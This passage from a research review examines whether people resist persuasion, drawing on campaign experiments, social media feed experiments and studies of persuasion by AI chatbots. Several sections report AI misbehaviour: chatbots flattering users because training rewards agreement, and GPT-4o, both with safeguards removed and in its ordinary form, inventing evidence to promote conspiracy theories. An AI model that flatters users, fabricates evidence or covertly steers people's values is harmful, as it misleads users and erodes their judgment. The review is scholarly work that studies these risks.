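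Agenda-setting could change what people do without changing their values. A voter who cares about both security and equality may base her vote on security after a month of stories about burglary, and on equality after a month of stories about wages, without changing how she ranks the two. Whether twenty years of burglary stories would change her ranking is a separate question, and the slow-influence view is right only if they would.

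### Values that arrive without a claim

Imitation, reward and the wish to belong can pass on a value without any message. Suppose Ines grows up in a family that puts work before leisure, though nobody ever tells her that work matters more. Her parents come home late, her aunts praise the cousin who studies through the holidays, and the family jokes about the uncle who retired at fifty. Ines copies her parents, likes being praised and doesn't want to be laughed at. She hasn't heard a claim that she could test against her other beliefs, or seen a motive that might put her on guard.

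Films could teach her the same lesson. *Cultivation theory*, a chapter on the history of Gerbner's idea, draws on Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory for another account of media influence. In Bandura's theory, people learn by watching others, including people on screen, and seeing which conduct brings rewards.

By the time Ines is thirty, she will probably resist anyone who tells her to work less. Her resistance would illustrate the resilience view and its rival equally well. If her family and the films supplied the beliefs she checks new claims against, her vigilance now protects what they taught her. Traditions of Conflict makes the related objection to Mercier that people who reject whatever conflicts with their preconceptions are credulous about whatever fits them.

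Cultivation researchers expect adults to be hard to move. According to museum.tv, long viewing produces a set of "stable, resistant, and widely shared assumptions". Evidence that campaigns change few minds therefore doesn't count against their view, but it doesn't support it either, because the resilience view predicts the same thing. They have to show that heavy viewers hold different values from otherwise similar people who watch less, which is hard because heavy and light viewers differ in many other ways.

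A slow-influence theorist could therefore accept the first two steps of the four-step argument. She could also accept the third, if Ines's parents do not count as persuaders, but she would reject the fourth. An AI that writes stories, picks topics or gives praise could pass on values as families and television do, and people's skill at judging claims would not stop it.

### Signs of trust without their usual backing

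The AI-exception view is about claims that people do hear. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, accepts Mercier's evidence that mass persuasion usually fails but proposes a reason conversational AI might be an exception.

Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot about her brake pads instead of asking the mechanic. The chatbot doesn't sell repairs. It answers fluently and patiently, uses the right terms, and takes account of her daily drive over the mountain pass. These would be good reasons to trust a human adviser, because talking fluently about a technical subject takes knowledge and attending to someone else's problem takes effort. But a language model produces fluent, attentive text whether its answer is right or wrong. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The fluency and helpfulness are real, but they don't indicate knowledge or effort as they would in a person.

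People discount claims that are easy to make, such as an advertiser's boast that his product is the best. Maynard thinks this is because they can see that anyone could make the boast and that the advertiser wants their money. A chatbot's answer looks as though it took expertise and care, and the chatbot has no obvious motive, although the company behind it may have one. On his reading of the theory, people exercise vigilance by looking for reasons to doubt a claim, and they provisionally accept it when they find none. Nadia might therefore accept a wrong answer even though nobody meant to deceive her.

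Maynard suggests two more ways a chatbot could get past Nadia's defences. She may ask it whether an argument is any good, which leaves the judging to the chatbot as well as the research. It may also flatter her, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which rewards answers that agree with the user. People can normally spot a flatterer by asking what he wants, but the chatbot's flattery comes from training and serves no plan that she could detect. Flattery would often help keep Nadia's values stable, since a chatbot that agrees with them gives her no reason to change them. It could also make her hold them more rigidly than she otherwise would.

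Maynard acknowledges that most of this is hypothesis. There is good evidence for some parts of it. People rate statements that are easy to read as more likely to be true, and training on human ratings makes models more sycophantic. But nobody has directly tested whether these effects together amount to a failure of vigilance. He is even more tentative about the idea that sophisticated users are at greater risk. They use AI more, and they may trust themselves to catch its mistakes. A good programmer will spot an invented function name, for example, but may not notice that the AI has changed how she thinks about the problem.

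Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, replies to Mercier directly. He agrees that people are hard to deceive, but thinks this is because human speakers have something to lose. People who speak confidently risk their reputation, and eventually lose it if they are often wrong. Listeners can also weigh a speaker's interests. Developers train AI models to give answers that readers like, so the models sound trustworthy without being accountable in this way. On Kubsch's account, vigilance still works as it always did, but the cues it relies on are no longer informative.

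It is also harder to trace a chatbot's claim to its source. Listeners can often find out who first made a human claim, but a chatbot draws on more sources than it can cite, and its invented references look like real ones. Kubsch thinks readers make up for the missing source by imagining a speaker. Someone who thinks of science as technical and certain will read the chatbot's confident jargon and imagine an expert. Someone whose community scientists have harmed may imagine a person to be wary of, and reject a correct answer for equally poor reasons.

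That leaves the content of the claim to check. Kubsch's example is a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the AI replies that each bounce uses up some energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject the answer at once. But suppose it cites the work-energy theorem and says that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises and so dissipates some of its energy. This is also wrong, because the ball gets that energy back on the way down, but it doesn't obviously clash with anything the student has in mind. She has to notice that she can't connect the answer to what she knows and look further, even though its confident wording makes it tempting to stop.

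Kubsch writes about science, where there is a right answer. If his argument holds there, it should hold more strongly for values, where people have less to check a claim against. He also accepts that vigilance doesn't protect people when an AI influences them without asserting anything, and that the safeguard must then be built into the system's design. The AI-exception view and the slow-influence view agree on that point.

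His account is partly untested too. Studies show that students who let AI do the work learn less, but none has measured students' vigilance and checked whether more vigilant students catch more of an AI's confident errors.

An experiment by Geoff Tomaino and his colleagues suggests another way AI might weaken people's defences. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person. A language model wrote all the replies, so any difference between the groups came from what people believed about the speaker. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. This supports the AI-exception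 view, though for a reason that neither Maynard nor Kubsch gives, and on questions few people care much about.

Other evidence suggests that AI doesn't need a special way to get past people's defences. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) attributes AI's advantage to how much information it can supply quickly. After coaching, human experts did as well as an AI that had to write at human speed and length. If the amount of information fully explains the advantage, AI persuades people by giving them more reasons, and they respond to those reasons, which fits the resilience view.

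### Learning, distrust and scarce attention

Defenders of the resilience view can also reply that people will adapt, since much of their vigilance is learned. Maynard himself notes that people became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and he expects repeated, obvious errors to make them warier of AI. Kubsch describes readers who have learned to treat an admission of uncertainty as a good sign and unbroken confidence as a bad one. But people have to discover errors to learn from them. Nadia will find out if the chatbot was wrong about her brakes, but if it gradually leads her to care less about privacy, nothing will happen that she would recognise as an error.

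Many people also distrust AI for some purposes. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. The students trusted AI less than they trusted adults or their peers. They mostly chose AI for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral ones. This is encouraging for the resilience view, because moral questions are the closest to values. But the students who trusted other people least were the most likely to choose AI, so the people most open to its influence may be those with the fewest other advisers. The sample is far too small to show how common distrust of AI is.

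Simon relies on a different obstacle. He thinks it is easy to be persuasive, but difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. One estimate he cites, by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, is that persuading a voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is much smaller than one would expect, given that a chatbot's words cost almost nothing. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that AI can win a debate but cannot make anyone listen, and finds no evidence that its success in experiments has carried over outside them.

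Political chatbots have to find an audience, so scarce attention is a strong objection to fears about them. The objection is much weaker for an assistant that people already consult every day about their work, health and families, because it has their attention before it says anything about politics or values. Huxiu thinks people often exaggerate the dangers of new media, but it worries that if one AI became the usual way to search, shop and follow politics, even a small effect per conversation would give its owner great power.

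### Where the three views make different predictions

If the resilience view is right, campaigns should change few minds even among people who see them, and a government that controls every newspaper should still struggle to change what its citizens value. The slow-influence view allows for weak campaigns, but it is right only if small influences accumulate over the years instead of fading, and if people who have long lived with one set of messages end up with different values from similar people who have not.

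The AI-exception view predicts that people will change their views more when an AI gives them reasons than when a person gives them the same reasons. For the view to hold, this difference must also persist as people get used to AI, and it must appear on questions they care about as well as on questions such as when to exercise.

All three views also depend on when people acquire their values and how much those values change afterwards. If Ines's priorities were settled by age fifteen, her resistance at thirty is weak evidence of where they came from. If they were still changing at thirty, researchers can ask what was changing them and whether an AI could do the same.

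## How far campaigns and media messages change minds

Political campaigns are a good test of step 2, the claim that messages change people little. They spend billions of dollars trying to change minds, they reach people in ordinary life, and researchers can randomize who hears from them. Most of the evidence is from the United States, and it bears on values only indirectly because it concerns votes and attitudes.

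### The first minimal-effects studies

During the 1940 presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed about 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, and interviewed them up to seven times. In *The People's Choice* (1944), they reported that about half already knew in May how they would vote, and that only about 8 per cent switched sides. The campaign gave most people reasons for a choice they had already made. The researchers thought this was because people mostly read and listened to their own side, and because their families, friends and workmates tended to vote alike and discouraged waverers from switching.

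In *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), a review of existing research, Joseph Klapper similarly concluded that mass media ordinarily reinforce what people already think. Klapper argued that people choose messages they agree with, interpret and remember them in ways that suit their views, and belong to groups that share those views. He expected the media to have more influence where these forces were absent, such as on a new issue on which nobody had an opinion yet. Researchers came to call this view "minimal effects".

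Mercier argues that persuasion is weak because people check the messages they hear and reject them. But many of Lazarsfeld's voters hardly heard the other side at all, so their stable opinions do not show that they are good at screening messages.

The early studies also had no control group, so they could not distinguish a campaign that had no effect from two opposing campaigns whose effects cancelled out. A randomized field experiment can tell these apart, because an opponent cannot target its response only at people in the treatment group.

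### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments in which real American campaigns chose the message and the voters, and reached them by mail, by phone, on the doorstep, or through television and online advertising. In general elections, where a Republican usually runs against a Democrat, contact during the last two months had an average effect of about zero on which candidate people chose. The best estimate was that it persuaded one voter in 800, and the highest estimate the evidence could support was one in 175. In the experiments that used precinct vote counts rather than surveys, the average effect was −0.02 percentage points.

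The evidence was thinnest for personal contact, which one would expect to work best. Across the eight existing studies of personal contact near an election, the average effect was −2 points, but the true figure could have been anywhere from about −5 to +1. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Seven were randomized, and the other two compared how opinions changed among voters the canvassers had reached and voters they had not.

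In the randomized studies, Working America first invited voters by mail to take online surveys with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that few would connect the surveys with a later visit. A canvasser then went to each house and gave voters who came to the door either the political pitch or a placebo message, so the researchers could compare two groups who had both answered the door. In the pitch, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter's family, explained that the organization belonged to no party, and went through the candidates' records on that issue. Both groups were later surveyed about the candidates.

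In the experiments that measured opinion within two months of the 2016 election, the estimated average effect was −0.005 SD, or between 2 points down and 2 points up. When Kalla and Broockman combined their results with the older ones, personal contact near an election had an average effect of 0.58 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66), and mail, advertising and other impersonal contact had an average effect of 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83). These data are consistent with no effect or a small positive one. At the top of the range for personal contact, a candidate would gain one vote from every 60 conversations.

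Bad canvassing does not explain the result. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points, nearly three times the average for other primaries. Too many visits from canvassers do not explain it either, because the vast majority of voters had received no other persuasive visit.

Kalla and Broockman think the difference is due to the party label and what voters already know. In a primary all the candidates belong to one party, so the label doesn't help voters choose between them. In a general election the label decides the vote for most people, whose views on the issues increasingly match their party's anyway. By the last weeks voters have also seen most of the available information in the news and remembered as much of it as they care to. This supports step 2 better than step 1, because a voter who learns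 nothing new from a canvasser at her door has nothing to screen.

### When campaigns did change votes

Campaign contact had effects in two circumstances. The first was when contact came early and researchers measured its effects immediately. Four studies also tracked later effects, and the table gives the change in support for the candidate in percentage points.

| Contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Contact near the election |
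|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television, Rick Perry's campaign for governor | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | +5.8 | +1.9 | not measured |

Only the figures in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect of Perry's television advertising disappeared within a week. Forgetting could explain the second column but not the third, where the same kind of contact had no clear effect even at first. People changed their views when one campaign reached them before the others had started, and drifted back once the news and the rival campaign gave them other things to think about.

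This supports step 2 more than step 4. It suggests that a single message has little lasting effect, but many competing messages helped voters return to their earlier choice.

The second circumstance was a candidate with an unusually unpopular position and a large effort to find voters who would object to it. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find people who shared its position. Many of them did not realize that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. The group sent them letters telling them so, which moved the vote by 3.9 points. The voters who switched candidates did so because they were still committed to abortion rights and had learned a fact that made that commitment relevant to their choice.

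In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left leaflets attacking the Republican governor over a law that barred transgender people from bathrooms matching their gender identity. The leaflets appeared to move Black voters towards the Democrat and white voters away. The organization had not predicted this and found out only because it had run an experiment. It then took many white voters off its list. In their summary for campaigners, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman estimate that targeting guided by experiments gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than the usual methods would have. They caution in the original article that the few positive results near election day could be flukes. If the results are real, an average effect of zero can hide people moving in opposite directions, and a persuader able to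 experiment on everyone would find more of the people who can be persuaded.

This evidence leaves out three ways a campaign could affect an election. Candidates may win votes by changing their positions, which no leaflet experiment tests. Campaigns can also get people to vote who otherwise would not have, and Working America's canvassing in North Carolina raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points. Finally, most of the experiments measured the effect of one contact, so many effects too small to detect could still add up over a whole campaign.

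### Advertisements that people have to watch

A field experiment cannot separate resistance from inattention, but a survey experiment comes closer. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 Americans in 59 experiments during the campaign. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale and voting intentions by less than one percentage point. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and early and late in the race, so the small average was not the result of large opposite effects cancelling out. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* lists eight wrong numbers in the published paper but does not change its conclusions. Coppock called the effects "small but detectable" in *Political ads have little persuasive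 power* (2020) and thought they could decide a close election.

Campaigns' own tests found similar results with much more data. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every experiment that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 advertisements or a public service film on a subject such as smoking, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Because the archive was complete, it included any advertisements that failed to persuade.

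The average advertisement raised that likelihood by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races. In 2020 it raised it by 1.2 points in races below the presidency and by 0.8 in the presidential race. This pattern fits the idea that advertisements work partly by giving people new information, since almost everyone already knew a great deal about Donald Trump and fewer knew much about a candidate for Congress.

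The advertisements varied in how well they worked. The standard deviation of their true effects was about half the average effect, so it was common for one to be 50 per cent better than average. In the presidential race, the standard deviation was about 0.3 points. If the effects followed a bell curve, an advertisement better than 97 out of 100 others would have moved viewers by about 1.5 points. Hewitt and colleagues also had research assistants code each advertisement for features that scholars and consultants think matter, such as tone, messenger, emotional appeal and whether it gave new facts. These features predicted little, and what worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. If voters had a general weakness that professionals knew how to exploit, advertisements that exploited it should have done better in both years.

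Campaign messages have far smaller effects outside surveys. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* repeats the original article's estimate that the effects shrink about a hundredfold, from 1.5 percentage points to 0.015. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed digital advertisements more than 1.1 million times in a field test and also found only a very small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

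*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports an experiment that removed political advertising from the feeds of some of the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the study for six weeks before the 2020 election. It detected no effect on political knowledge or polarization. However, most of the presidential advertisements were aimed at the party's own supporters, and their most common purpose was fundraising, so removing them is a weak test of whether such advertising can persuade opponents. The results also do not rule out a useful gain in votes. A Cato Institute brief on the experiment puts the upper limit at 30 net votes per $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 for television.

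### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

A feed can influence people even without campaign messages, because it determines which news and which of their friends' posts they see. Before the 2020 election, researchers from universities and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, altered the feeds of users who had agreed to take part.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed half of their 23,377 participants less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. On a typical day, a person with an ordinary feed viewed 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while a person with the altered feed viewed 255, 92 of them from such sources. After up to three months, the two groups were almost identical on eight measures of political attitudes, including dislike of the other party, extremity and belief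 in false claims. Seven of the eight differences were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out any of 0.12 or more.

Other changes to the feed had much the same result. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranking algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a related experiment in which cutting reshared posts did not reduce polarization either. When Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) had people leave the platforms before the vote, their political views changed little or not at all (*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020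 Election*).

Nyhan and colleagues are cautious about reading these results as proof of resistance. Politics and news each made up only about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, and people also get information from television and from each other. Removing like-minded content might also have less effect than adding it would.

Most participants had been using these platforms for years. Suppose Facebook had gradually made a man more hostile to the other party between 2010 and 2020. Changing his feed for three months would undo this only if a constant supply of posts was keeping his hostility going. The experiments therefore tested whether attitudes depend on the present feed, and could not show what earlier feeds had done. Similarly, taking an AI assistant away from someone who has used it for ten years could not show what her attitudes would have been without its influence.

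### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The researchers worked without the company's help in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed, and a quarter the chronological one.

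Among users who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to 5 people in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided question. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They also gave higher priority to inflation, immigration and crime. Among users who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed changed none of these attitudes.

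The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts and kept following them afterwards. On a chronological feed, users who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm would have seen 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those who had not. This could explain why switching off the algorithm at Meta had changed nothing, since it had already influenced whom people followed. Another possible reason is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were already more open to such messages.

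Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities. This fits the distinction between attitudes and values, although the experiment did not measure values. The change in priorities looks like agenda-setting, which can happen without a change in values.

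However, a change to people's social media feeds can shift their feelings towards the other party if it is designed to. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 users of X install a browser extension. A language model scored the political posts in their feeds for signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules. For one week, the extension moved the highest-scoring posts down for some users and added more of them for others. Users who saw fewer became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. These changes are small for an individual, but Americans' feelings had taken about three years to cool by as much. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the results do not show how long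 the changes lasted.

Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. They could distrust whoever wrote a particular post, but the selection of posts contained no claim for them to check. This somewhat supports the slow-influence view, though one week is too short to show that such effects accumulate.

People also responded to speakers they kept listening to. During the 2024 election, researchers encouraged younger adults to follow five video creators matched to their interests, and used paid quizzes to get them to watch (*How social media creators shape mass politics*, 2025). Those who followed progressive-minded creators moved to the left on policy. This is consistent with Mercier's theory, since followers have time to hear a creator's arguments and come to trust her.

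*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) describes a weakness that all these experiments share. When an experiment changes one person's feed, her friends' feeds stay the same, and their posts still reach her. An algorithm that changed what everyone wrote and shared could have a much larger effect than any experiment on separate individuals would detect.

### Whether small effects mean that people resist

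Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) collects survey experiments in which people on opposite sides of an issue moved in the same direction, and by similar small amounts, when they received the same information. Both sides updated a little, whereas "resistance" suggests that people hear a message and refuse it. Suppose supporters of gun control rate it at 80 out of 100 on average and opponents rate it at 20. After reading an argument for it, they might rate it at 82 and 22. The gap between them is still 60 points, so someone who measured only the gap would conclude that the argument had no effect, even though both groups had moved toward it.

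Open vigilance predicts these shifts, and they are compatible with step 2 as long as they stay small and fade. They count against reading step 2 as a claim that people's views are fixed. If a widely used AI moved everyone two points in the same direction, people would still disagree as much as before, and there would be no unaffected group to compare them with.

It is also unclear what a small shift shows. Broockman and Kalla later distinguished two reasons why campaigns might persuade so few people. Voters may stay loyal to their party whatever they learn, or they may already have most of the relevant information. The results described above suggest that information explains a large part of it, since advertisements had larger effects in races with less famous candidates, and a single new fact changed votes in Oregon. Someone who changes her mind little because she has already heard the arguments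 might change it a good deal if she heard a new one.

Competition between messages may do as much to keep opinion steady as anything inside the voter. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that opinion depends heavily on whether leaders agree. Early in the Vietnam War, when leaders of both parties backed it, the Americans who followed politics most closely were the most likely to support it. After the leaders divided, attentive liberals turned against the war while attentive conservatives mostly did not. On this view, opinion may stay steady during an election campaign because two strong influences offset each other.

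Kalla and Broockman's randomized experiments rule out the version of this idea in which rivals merely win back as many voters as a campaign persuades. But their own explanation also relies on competition, because they think a message loses its effect once voters have heard the other side. Step 2 is therefore well supported where people hear competing messages, and much less so where the messages all favor one side, as they might for a loyal viewer of partisan television or in a society whose AI assistants shared a slant.

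Broockman and Kalla had also found a clear exception to minimal effects. *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) describes canvassers in Miami who talked to voters for about ten minutes about transgender people. The canvassers asked more than they argued, inviting voters to remember a time when they were judged for being different and to consider whether that helped them see what transgender people go through. These voters became markedly less prejudiced than voters who had talked about recycling. The effect was larger than the average fall in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012, and it lasted at least three months. The voters were also more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after hearing arguments against it.

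A patient conversation that draws on a person's own experience can change minds much more than leaflets and advertisements do. Chatbots can also hold conversations, and Kalla and colleagues have since tested one in a trial. Step 2 therefore needs narrower wording: brief, one-way messages from partisan sources change people little when rivals are also speaking. It is less clear what the canvassing implies for step 3. Broockman and Kalla measured feelings about a group and support for a law, and a voter could have changed both by applying a belief in fairness that he already held to people he had previously left out.

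## How far conversations with AI change opinions

Chatbots avoid most of the limits that make campaign messages weak. A chatbot can talk for as long as the listener wants, answer her objections and bring up facts she hasn't read in any leaflet. Step 2, the claim that messages change people little, could therefore be wrong about AI even if it is right about leaflets. Researchers have mostly studied how these conversations affect opinions about policies and candidates.

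### What ten minutes of conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

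After talking with the leading models of early 2025, participants ended up about 9 to 12 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The back-and-forth accounted for part of this shift. People who only read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved about 7 points, while those who talked with it moved about 10, or 41 per cent more. With the later GPT-4.5, talking moved people 52 per cent more than reading. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect, or roughly four points.

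Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the strategy they told the models to use. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Models told to use deep canvassing, the method behind the lasting changes in Miami, did worse than those told only to be persuasive, and so did models told to recast the issue in moral terms. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information about the participant's own opinions and background added less than half a point on average, and never more than one, which counts against the theory behind Cambridge Analytica's personalised advertising.

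People who change their minds when they hear new evidence are doing what open vigilance predicts. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Opinions about candidates moved less, at least in the United States. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin of MIT and his colleagues asked voters before the 2024 election to explain their preferences, then gave the explanations to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for about six minutes. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Harris, and Harris supporters more than two towards Trump. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the larger shift at about four times the average effect of the advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbots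 had larger effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The small American effect fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation for weak campaigns, since few Americans had much left to learn about Trump. About a third of the shift remained when Lin's team measured it again later, PsyPost reports. A chatbot barred from using facts had less than half the effect.

The advantage over advertisements holds across models from different companies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four developers in experiments with 19,145 people. The models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

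*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes an experiment on spoken conversations with an AI, in which 616 people rated whether something had gone "too far" or "not far enough" on a scale from −5 to 5. Talking with the AI changed their opinions even when it had no explicit instruction to persuade them, and the size and direction of the change depended on the stance it took. An assistant could therefore shift the opinion of a user who only wants to discuss a subject.

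### Debaters, canvassers and a charity

Some of these effects might occur in any good conversation. To find out, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and included four world champion debaters. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy issues, with the following results.

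| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
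| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy being argued for, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human. That is a problem for step 2, which relies on most people not changing sides.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, human and artificial, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive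 they were.

It is unclear why the number of claims matters so much. Each claim may persuade people a little, or a long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that persuades a particular listener. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, which would be a much poorer reason to change their minds.

A fourth experiment tested whether the advantage extended to donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, but it is harder to dismiss than a rating on a scale.

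Most of these changes faded. Huxiu had criticised news coverage for opening with a woman who moved from 0 to 84.7 on the agreement scale, since a rating given straight after a chat may not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Huxiu's caution was justified, but an effect of nearly two points after at least five months is large for one conversation of about 15 minutes.

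### When the evidence is false

If people mainly respond to evidence, they can still be misled when they fail to recognise bad evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Their first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o complied just as readily and had similar effects.

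One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the AI gave invented evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. It fell to 10 per cent after the false claims were corrected in a second conversation.

In the first experiment, such corrections brought average belief down to about six points below where it had started. Truth had other advantages. Arguments against the theories changed belief by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of people, compared with 7 per cent for arguments in favour. The AI's arguments against the theories also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while its arguments in favour had little. Participants may have been more careful about what they would repeat in public, where a mistake could damage their reputation.

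Still, they rated the AI's arguments as better when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it attacked one, and trusted AI more afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same weakness in their contest with human experts. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with how many of the claims were false (0.05). This is a serious difficulty for step 1, because people in these conversations could hardly tell true evidence from false, even though they could tell when evidence was missing.

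The theory of open vigilance can explain some of this. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had chosen subjects on which they were undecided, so they had few firm beliefs to check a claim against, and they could not inspect an invented document as they could a physical object. But people who consult an AI on unfamiliar subjects will often be in the same position.

Costello and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard, telling the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. Its effect when arguing for the theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while it remained about as good at talking people out of them. A later model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. The remaining effect may be partly due to accurate claims that mislead by what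 they leave out, a problem that researchers on the earlier political experiments raised in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

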